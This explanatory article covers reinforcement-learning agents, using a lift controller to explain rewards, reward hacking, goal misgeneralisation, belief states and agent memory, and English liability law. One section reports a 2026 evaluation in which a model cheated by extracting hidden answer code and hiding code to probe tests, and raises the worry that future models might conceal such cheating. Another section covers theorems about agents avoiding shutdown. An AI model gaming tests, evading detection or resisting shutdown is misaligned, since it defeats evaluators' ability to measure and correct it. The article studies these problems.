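# Reinforcement-learning agents that act over time: autonomy, control and legal responsibility

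## How a reinforcement-learning agent works and what the law asks about its acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots, recommend videos and, more recently, operate computers on a person's behalf. The trained program is an agent, meaning a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions. Lawyers use the same word for a person who acts for another, and calling that person a legal agent helps avoid confusion.

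A reinforcement-learning agent can harm people or cause them to lose money through an act that no person chose. Its designers set a goal and a training procedure, but training produces a way of pursuing the goal that nobody wrote down. How far people can control an agent, and who is legally responsible for what it does, depend a good deal on how it is built.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

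Lift control shows the parts clearly because it is an old problem in the field and small enough to describe in full. In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) simulated the six lifts and fifteen floors of a building at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using a month of button presses recorded there. They trained an agent to run the simulated lifts.

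Suppose someone on the seventh floor presses the "up" button. The agent receives an observation of 28 numbers: the floor and direction of the call, the time of day, the day of the week, and for each lift its position, speed, load and a measure of how busy it is. Its action is to choose which lifts to send. It may send one, two or three of the six, which gives 41 possible choices. Each lift it sends then follows fixed rules, adding the floor to its list of stops and making all the stops in its direction of travel before reversing. The simulation updates the agent's score ten times a second until somebody presses another button, and then the agent must choose again.

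The agent's score is called the reward. Every tenth of a second, the agent loses 0.01 points for each passenger who is waiting or riding. It loses the same amount for each moving lift, which roughly accounts for energy use. It gains 2 points when a passenger boards and 2 more when the passenger arrives. It loses 10 points when a lift that is already full stops for a call. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet balanced these weights by hand. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run is called a trajectory.

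Strictly speaking, a state is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. An observation can leave out some of that information. A lift controller rarely has the full state, because it cannot tell how many people stand behind one button press, or where they want to go, until they board and press a button inside. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet nonetheless call their 28 numbers the state, a common simplification. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a starker example, a text game in which the agent enters "go south" and gets back a line about standing in front of a garden, while the rest of the game's world stays hidden. Such an agent does better if it keeps some record of what has happened, and whatever it keeps and uses is its internal state.

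The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy need not be learned. The comparison system in the Amsterdam work is a formula that a person wrote and others can read, and many ThyssenKrupp lifts still use it. For each lift, it estimates how long the new passenger would take to reach the right floor and adds the delay to everyone that lift is already serving, then sends the lift with the lowest total. The learned policy is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each of the 41 choices and takes the choice with the highest estimate. Early in training it chose at random, and over ten million decisions it came to rely mostly on its estimates. It ended up about 2 seconds per passenger better than the formula, or roughly 10 percent, though it used more energy.

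Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones weighted less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here R<sub>t+1</sub> is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts; the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, with γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 20. Since nobody knows the rewards in advance, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

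The Amsterdam agent used a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per decision, so a reward fourteen decisions ahead counts for about half its full weight, and one 45 decisions ahead for about a tenth. Decisions in the training data came about 33 seconds apart on average. At that rate, a penalty due in half an hour has about 6 percent of its full weight when the agent makes its choice. In a busy spell, with a decision every five seconds, it has practically none, though the first minutes of a long wait still count. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet also tried discounting by elapsed time, but dropped it because the gaps between calls ranged from a tenth of a second to hours at night, which made learning unstable. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it also determined how far ahead the controller plans, so a lawyer asking why a lift came late might well start there.

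### One decision-maker

A problem is "single-agent" when its mathematical model has one decision-maker and treats everything else as environment. Engineers usually draw the boundary between the two at the limit of what the agent can change at will, rather than at a physical edge, so the motors, the doors and the calculation of the reward are all part of the environment. People are part of it too. The Amsterdam simulation represents a passenger as a button press, a weight of around 75 kilograms and a destination that becomes known later.

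The number of agents is thus partly a modelling choice. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet use one agent to control all six lifts, whereas Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, in a 1998 study they cite, gave each lift its own agent and had the agents learn at the same time.

Under this convention, the caretaker who could switch the controller off, the owner who pays for it and the passenger who is late all enter the model as things that happen to the agent. The model contains no duty towards any of them unless a designer puts one there, through the reward or through limits on the actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) lists two related questions that a designer has to settle, namely whether people are part of the state and whether the observations include their behaviour. It adds that the answers bear on privacy and on the manipulation of behaviour.

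### Predictors and agents

Much of machine learning only predicts, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent acts. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a video app. A predictor estimates how long a given user will watch a given video. An agent picks the next video and plays it, with the aim of increasing the watching time, which is its reward.

Responsibility depends on whether a person comes between a system's output and its effect. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes a system that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies. As a rule, nothing happens to the patient until somebody reads the system's diagnosis and acts on it, and a court can ask whether that person was right to rely on it. A lift controller's output is already the act, and the lift has moved before anyone could review the choice. The distinction is less clear where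 there is no senior pathologist, which is where the diagnostic system is meant to be used, because the person who still has to act on the diagnosis may be unable to check it.

A single system can produce both text and actions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, and divides their output into these two kinds. Text is meant to be read and changes nothing outside the system by itself. Actions call up tools or alter a physical or simulated environment. In a shopping test described in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the model reads a web page along with its instructions and may respond with a command to click "buy now". On a real site, that click would make a purchase, while a paragraph recommending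 the product would only be advice.

### Frozen agents, agents with memory and agents that learn in use

Agents also differ in what can change after release, and this decides how much a test before release can tell anyone about behaviour afterwards.

A frozen agent has a policy that its developer trained before release and that no longer changes. The Amsterdam controller is frozen, although it has so far run only in simulation. Making it favour saving energy over speed would require changing the reward weights and retraining it. A frozen agent can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its observations change. When Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet made the simulated passenger groups one and a half times and then twice as large as in training, the agent sent fewer lifts to each call and still beat the formula. If a tester gave it the same 28 numbers as input, it would make the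 same choice each time.

An agent with memory is a frozen agent that stores information during use, so its behaviour can change while its learned parameters stay the same. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, saves each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult patches. He calls this learning, and in ordinary speech it is. But if the rule for using the pictures stays fixed, an engineer could return the vehicle to its state at launch by erasing the stored data. The engineer could also inspect the data to find out which picture had led to a wrong turn.

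An agent that learns in use keeps updating its policy from feedback after release. Gilbert and colleagues compare an ordinary thermostat, which switches the furnace on and off by a fixed rule, with a smart one that also adjusts the rule according to how steady it has kept the room's temperature. New experience changes the same parameters that hold the agent's original training, so there is no separate store to wipe, and the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier parameters to restore the earlier behaviour.

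A policy trained by reinforcement learning may or may not keep changing in use. The Amsterdam agent, for example, learned over ten million simulated decisions and then stopped. Matthias wrote that reinforcement learning removes the distinction between training and use, but that is true only of agents that keep learning in use.

The point matters most for language-model agents. Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models in a form that Zhang and colleagues describe as a single-step problem, in which the model gets one prompt, gives one response and receives one score, and the episode ends. The newer form has many steps, with tools, partial observations and a discounted return like the one above. At each step the model chooses based on its history, which is everything it has read and done in that run. After release, the model's parameters can stay fixed while its history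 grows. Such a model is an agent with memory, because something it read at step 3 can alter what it does at step 30. The memory may end with the run, or the deployer (whoever puts the agent into service) may let the agent keep notes for the next run.

Such a system would belong to the class that learns in use only if it were updated after release. Whether that happens depends on the product, and the developer will know but an outsider may not. In a mixed case, a developer may collect users' interactions, train a new version on them and release it, so that the series learns from use although each version is frozen. Gilbert and colleagues note that even a plain predictor picks up this kind of feedback when its developer retrains it on new data.

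### The lift on floor 34

Matthias describes an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, run by a controller that learns in use. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the controller should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and when the conference ends, it has to adapt again. Elsewhere in the paper, such a controller leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting, at considerable cost.

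Matthias argues that the manufacturer could perhaps prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait and so cannot justly bear responsibility for it. He does not trace the wait to anything specific the controller had learned.

The story is fairly plausible. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet tested a second version of their agent, in which six branches of the network each decided whether one lift should answer a call. The branches coordinated badly, and sometimes no lift went at all, even though the agent lost 100 points each time. Its average waiting time was still similar to that of the better version, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. The better version could not make this mistake, because sending no lift was not one of its 41 choices. In this case at least, a designer could rule out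 the unwanted act beforehand by removing it from the list of choices, without having to predict when the agent would commit it.

An average can hide a long wait because the return is a sum. With the Amsterdam weights, and leaving discounting aside, one person who waits half an hour reduces the return by 180 points, as much as sixty people who wait thirty seconds each. A controller may strand one person because the reward for serving many others faster outweighs the penalty for that wait, or because it has learned badly. Another possibility is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by conduct that defeats the purpose of the reward. A court would want to know which of these explanations applied.

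In a second version of the case, which is not in the paper, someone on floor 34 falls ill, help cannot get up without a lift, and the half-hour delay leaves a lasting injury. The controller has acted as before, but the law is likely to treat the injured person differently from the executive. English negligence law compensates bodily injury much more readily than financial loss alone, which lawyers call pure economic loss. A claimant with only a financial loss usually has to show a special relationship with the defendant, such as reliance on professional advice, and an executive waiting for a lift has no such relationship with its manufacturer. Matthias concedes in a note that the legal interest of his example varies by country, and that under German law there may be no liability.

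### What a court asks

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The Taskforce is led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, and supported by the Ministry of Justice, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and names three features that make liability uncertain: an unpredictable relation between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. An agent that no longer learns can have all three, so on this account English law draws no line at learning after release, though an agent's capacity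 to learn will still affect what a careful person could have known about it, and when.

A court looks for a contract before it applies any of the general rules. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that a contract, for example between provider and user, will often determine who bears the risk. The tower's owner presumably has a contract with the lift manufacturer, but the executive and the patient probably have none. People in their position rely mainly on negligence, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk.

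The first question in a negligence claim is who owed the injured person a duty of care. Here it could be the developer who built the controller or the deployer, who is the tower's owner. SCL reports the Taskforce's view that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe such a duty. A lift controller is a very narrow application. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone else uses the model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way and causes harm.

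The next question is what caused the harm. The patient has to show that a prompt lift would have made a difference, which is partly a medical question. It also matters why the lift was late. If its controller learns in use, the delay may result from what it learned from weeks of other people's button presses.

Then the court asks whether anyone was at fault. It would compare what the developer and the owner did with what reasonable people in their place would have done, such as testing for the longest waits as well as the average, or acting on complaints from floor 34. Published work can help show what a careful developer ought to have known. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet write that their controller would need special provision for fires and out-of-service lifts before it could run the real building, and they suggest pairing it with a rule-based system for such cases. A developer who installed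 a similar controller without such provision would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. SCL reports that the Taskforce found it applies in England and Wales only in limited cases under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, typically where the AI is part of a tangible product. The Act does not cover most stand-alone software. It may well cover a controller sold as part of a lift, which could help the patient. It would not help the executive, because the Act covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss.

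All of these questions concern a person or a company, because an AI system has no legal personality in English law and cannot owe a duty. Attribution is a legal rule that treats an act or state of mind as that of a particular person or company. A related rule, vicarious liability, is one of the law's long-standing rules for people who act for others, and it makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the tower's manager carelessly ignored a week of warnings about floor 34, the company that employs the manager may have to pay. The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system as such. Unless strict liability applies, the patient's lawyers therefore cannot base the claim on the controller's choice of lift alone. They have to identify something that a person or company did or failed to do.

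## How a specified reward leads to conduct nobody asked for

Somebody has to write the reward for every reinforcement-learning agent, so the reward is an obvious place for a claimant to look for a human act. The owner of the office tower wants people to reach their floors quickly and nobody to be left behind. The reward captures this wish only roughly, because a computer has to calculate it from data such as button presses and the weight in each lift. Training then produces a policy that scored well in the situations it encountered. That policy may behave as though it had a goal of its own, different from both what the owner wants and what the reward measures.

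Reward hacking comes from the gap between what people want and the reward as written. Gilbert and colleagues describe it as following the letter of the specification but not the spirit of the activity. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is well specified. If a different goal earns just as much reward during training, the agent may learn to pursue that one, and its policy then departs from the reward when the two goals later require different actions.

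### A reward that favours stranding ten people

Suppose 1,000 people call a lift in the tower one morning. Under Policy A, each of them waits 40 seconds. Under Policy B, 990 of them wait 20 seconds, while the ten on floor 34 wait 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The mean wait under B is

$$\frac{990 \times 20 + 10 \times 1800}{1000} = 37.8 \text{ seconds}$$

If the reward depends only on the mean wait, B is the better policy, and successful training will favour it over A. The Amsterdam weights give the same ranking if riding time, energy use and discounting are ignored. The ten people could wait almost 34 minutes before the two policies scored equally.

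A penalty on the square of each wait reverses the choice. The mean squared wait is 1,600 under A, and under B it is

$$\frac{990 \times 20^2 + 10 \times 1800^2}{1000} = 32{,}796$$

Squaring the waits is an old idea in lift engineering, and Crites and Barto used it in their 1998 work. It penalises long waits heavily but does not forbid them. If the ten people on floor 34 waited five minutes each, Policy B would still beat Policy A on squared waits. Discounting also weakens the remedy, because the heaviest part of the penalty comes at the end of a long wait, when it counts least in the agent's choice. A fixed limit on any single wait would rule out Policy B, but that is a constraint on the agent's actions, which works differently from a reward.

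Designers also add rewards for things that nobody wants for their own sake. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet gave their agent points when a passenger boards. They did this because, at busy times, the agent may make many more decisions before that passenger gets out, which makes it hard to learn which decision helped. This bonus is fairly safe as long as each passenger boards only once, but it would be riskier if the agent could collect it repeatedly for the same passenger. In a boat-racing game that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the boat went round in circles picking up bonus items instead of following the track.

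### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call the reward as written a proxy, and they call the reward that would express what people want the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

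That is, π is worse than π′ by the true reward but better by the proxy. If squared waiting time stands in for what people in the tower care about, and mean waiting time is the proxy, then B is π and A is π′.

A proxy reward can leave out something the owner wants and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. If it covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. As a rough rule, a designer can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in.

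This safety disappears once the agent may act partly at random. Suppose the robot can clean the whole house with a probability of one in six and otherwise do nothing. On average it cleans half a room, which is worse for the owner than a clean kitchen. But under the two-room reward, the gamble scores one third on average and the clean kitchen scores zero. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite models where the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

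The general argument also uses a gamble, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of a run to choose between the best policy and the worst. For any other policy, some weighting of the coin gives the same average true reward as that policy, and some weighting gives the same average proxy reward. If these weightings differ, a weighting halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If they are the same for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

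Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict, since a hackable reward need not lead to any hacking. The definition covers policies that training would never find, as well as policies that would serve people well but score badly, such as that of a dishwashing agent that happened to solve climate change. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward, though the theorem does not guarantee that the designer has picked it.

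*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding definition, which Laidlaw and others proposed in 2024. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the lifts, the reference could be the hand-written formula already in use. The definition would then compare the trained controller with a system the building could have had anyway, which seems closer to what a court would want to know.

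Experiments suggest that training finds bad policies fairly often. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and others, in 2022, wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some such experiments, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who had looked only at the early results would have thought the proxy was sound.

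### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

A similar problem now complicates tests of language-model agents. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Elsewhere it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass.

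The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR judged, partly from other test scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research work.

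This test aims to find out what the model can do within the rules, and the score is a proxy for that. But METR observed a model that had already been trained, so its result does not show that a badly written reward taught the model to cheat. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

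Developers can penalise cheating during training, but only the cheating they detect. Detected cheating is a proxy for actual cheating, and a model can reduce it either by behaving honestly or by hiding what it does. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly open. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

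### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

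Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not determine which of the two the agent would learn. To test whether the agent had learned to head for the wall behind the coin, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a program that chose at random among three moves to the right got it in 55.50 percent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

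In the original experiment, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what to vary because they had set up the coincidence themselves.

Competence can make this kind of failure worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and steadily lost points, although it could observe the losses. It would usually have lost no points by standing still. Shah and colleagues attribute the wrong goal to the agent because its behaviour fits that goal well, without assuming that it represents a goal internally or has desires.

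The lifts could fail in the same way. Suppose the tower's controller learned from months of mornings when the crowd was always in the lobby. It may have learned to favour either the lobby or the longest queue, and both would have earned the same reward. The two policies would behave differently if a conference drew the crowd to floor 34. A penalty on squared waits would not prevent the mistake if the training data contained no such conference. The Amsterdam test with larger groups would probably not reveal it either, because it changed how many people came but not where they gathered.

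An agent that keeps learning while in use may create the new situation itself. Shah and colleagues ran an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at it, it usually cleared the whole area and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down.

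Langosco and colleagues point out that unwanted conduct scores well on the reward as written in reward hacking, but badly in goal misgeneralisation. This difference would help an investigator find the cause. If the half-hour wait on floor 34 came with a high return, the specified reward probably caused it. If the return was low, the controller may have been competently serving the wrong floors, or it may have been incompetent. The Amsterdam version that sometimes sent no lift at all looks incompetent, because it scored badly and served no evident goal.

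### Keeping options open

An agent may also pursue what researchers call an instrumental goal, which is something that helps it achieve another goal. Leaving idle lifts on floor 34 during a conference earns no reward in itself, but it shortens later waits. Several writers have argued that very capable agents will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both would help with almost any goal.

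*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. To illustrate, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to three rooms, in any of which the agent can stay forever. If four different rewards are assigned to these four outcomes in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, and one of the rooms gets it in the rest. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in most cases, although none of these rewards is given for survival itself.

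Turner and colleagues define the power that an agent has in state s as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the highest expected return the agent could get from state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages the result over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. The fraction in front puts this average on the scale of a single step's reward. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of one half, and a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of two thirds.

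"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that when one action leads to a copy of the options another action offers, plus more, the first action tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. This holds at every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, a looser condition is enough, and it covers many environments in which shutdown is a dead end. In Pac-Man, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, including ones that do not resemble the game's score. By the same reasoning, a household robot would tend to avoid breaking a vase, so keeping options open can be harmless or even welcome.

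The theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained policies need not be optimal. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that their proofs cover only finite models in which the agent can observe the full state. Their "most" also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards with some care. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. The theorem is therefore a reason to test for such behaviour, but it is weak evidence about any particular agent. It has little bearing on the Amsterdam controller, which hardly looks beyond half an hour and cannot use any of its 41 actions to stop a caretaker from switching it off.

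Trained agents can acquire instrumental goals in a simpler way, by coming to treat a means to reward as something like an end. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, which was far from optimal.

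### What people chose and what they did not

No person chose the act in any of these cases. The developer of a controller that follows Policy B never decided to leave ten people on floor 34, but somebody decided to reward a low mean wait, and a few lines of arithmetic would have shown that this reward allows half-hour waits. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted the executive's wait. That may be true of that wait on that day, but the manufacturer could have known that its reward allowed such waits. His argument therefore seems weaker when the cause is reward hacking.

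It is stronger for goal misgeneralisation. The reward may contain no mistake, and the human choice lies in the training data. The developer would have had to notice that two things always occurred together in that data and might later separate. A developer simulating an office tower could reasonably include some conferences, since they are common there, but in a less familiar setting nobody may know what to vary.

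Gilbert and colleagues suggest looking for trouble before release by removing one term of the reward at a time and seeing how the agent's behaviour changes, which may show that a single term has too much influence. They also recommend recording measurements of behaviour that are not part of the reward. For the lifts, a natural choice would be the longest wait on each floor, which would expose Policy B at once.

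They add that choosing a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. Whether 990 people should each save 20 seconds if ten others each lose half an hour is a question of fairness, and an engineer may answer it without noticing by minimizing the mean wait rather than the squared wait. If the tower's owner, as deployer, asked for the lowest possible average wait, the owner helped to choose the reward. With a language-model agent, the user may also have some influence, since METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats.

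## Internal state and long sequences of action

The reward and the training data explain how an agent came to have its policy but not every action it takes, because the policy may use information kept from earlier steps as well as the current observation. An early mistake can therefore affect a much later choice, and longer runs give more opportunities for such mistakes.

### Acting on a history

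A problem is partially observable when the agent's observations leave out part of the state. The tower's controller receives only button presses, and a burst of calls from floor 34 may come from a conference or from one office going to lunch. Engineers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes with certain probabilities and each state makes some observations more likely than others. The whole history then predicts the future better than the latest observation does, so the agent generally has to use its history to do as well as possible. Gilbert and colleagues warn that designers often treat a problem as "memoryless", assuming that the present state contains everything relevant, and that this simplification can contribute to unintended risks.

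An agent's history of actions and observations gets longer at every step. Instead of using the whole history, the agent can act on a belief state, which gives each possible state a probability in light of that history (*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, 2011). *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls this summary lossless, meaning that an agent using it can do as well as one that remembers everything. This holds only if the agent starts with the right probabilities and calculates exactly, and exact calculation is hard when there are very many states.

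*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) gives the updating rule, which in slightly different notation is

$$b_t(s) = \frac{O(o_t \mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s')}{\sum_{u} O(o_t \mid u)\sum_{s'} T(u \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s')}$$

Here b<sub>t</sub>(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s at time t. T is the probability of moving from state s′ to state s after the previous action, and O is the probability of observation o<sub>t</sub> in state s. The agent predicts the probability of each state after its previous action, multiplies it by the probability of the new observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

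### Two bursts of calls

Suppose the controller starts the day by giving a conference on floor 34 a probability of 0.1. If there is one, the chance of a burst of calls in any ten minutes is 0.8, and if there is none, it is 0.1. To keep the sums short, suppose also that a conference lasts all day. After one burst the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.47$$

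A second burst raises it to 0.88. The controller sends idle lifts to wait on floor 34 whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| Ten-minute interval | Observation | Probability of a conference afterwards | Idle lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | burst | 0.47 | stay where they are |
| 2 | burst | 0.88 | go to floor 34 |
| 3 | quiet | 0.61 | remain on floor 34 |
| 4 | quiet | 0.26 | leave floor 34 |

The two bursts of button presses may be identical, but only the second moves the lifts, even though the controller's parameters have not changed. A tester who tried only one burst would see nothing happen and might wrongly conclude that bursts have no effect. The Amsterdam controller has no memory of this kind. To reproduce an action by the tower's controller, an investigator would need either its belief at the time or the history that produced that belief, so a useful log has to contain one of them.

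The rule also treats each burst as independent evidence, so 0.88 is too high if one coach party caused both bursts. The assumption that a conference lasts all day causes a larger error. After ten bursts in a row, the controller would need thirteen quiet intervals, more than two hours, before its estimated probability of a conference fell below 0.5. If the designer allows a one-in-ten chance in each interval that the conference has ended, and ignores the chance that another begins, two quiet intervals are enough. This small modelling choice therefore determines how long lifts stand idle on floor 34 after the crowd has gone, while people on other floors wait.

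### Where agents keep their state

Large learned agents rarely calculate a belief exactly. Many use a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, from one step to the next and combines it with each new observation. Training shapes the vector only through its effect on the return. No engineer assigns one of the numbers to "conference on floor 34", so people can't read the agent's inferences directly from the vector, and it may not retain everything important. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) describes a different approach, in which the agent learns the belief update itself.

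A language-model agent keeps much of its state as text. Its instructions, tool results and earlier output must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so the surrounding software may drop or summarise older material during a long run. The agent can save notes and files outside the window and load them again when they seem relevant.

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of such memories, distinguishes explicit experience, which people can read and edit, from implicit experience, which training absorbs into the model's parameters, changing the policy itself. Explicit notes are easier to check than a hidden vector, but a note such as "keep two lifts on floor 34" does not show whether the agent relied on it when making a particular choice.

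### Errors that survive in memory

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested what language-model agents should keep from one task to the next. Some agents kept raw records of their actions and the results, some kept rules and summaries inferred from those records, and some kept both. The experiment used three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science exercises. Each agent practised for ten rounds with its parameters fixed, and the researchers measured its success on tasks held back from the practice.

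Agents that kept both records and rules did worse than agents with records alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. On the science tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 20 percent of the time with records alone and 7.2 percent with both, while a standard agent without either kind of memory succeeded 9.4 percent of the time. The two exceptions were the shopping and science tasks with Gemma-4-31B-it, which did better with both.

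Wang and colleagues suspect a loop that they call error reproduction. The agent writes down a faulty rule and follows it, so the record of that run contains the faulty actions. Later the agent draws lessons from the record and arrives at the same rule again. Deleting the rule does not break the loop, because the records made while the agent followed it are still there. In the tower, a note about the conference would keep two lifts on floor 34, and the log would show them standing there day after day. If a caretaker deleted the note when the conference ended, an agent summarising the log might well write it again.

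The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence that stored rules can hurt performance. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which fit their account but do not prove that one caused the other. The lower success rates might also have a more ordinary cause, since rules and records share the same limited space when the agent retrieves its memories.

An earlier study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), tested the effect of stored errors more directly in AgentDriver, a driving agent that consults records of past cases. When the researchers replaced the agent's output with the correct path before storing it, the agent immediately performed better than when it stored its own output, mistakes included. In another test, they put errors into the initial memory and added nothing afterwards. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

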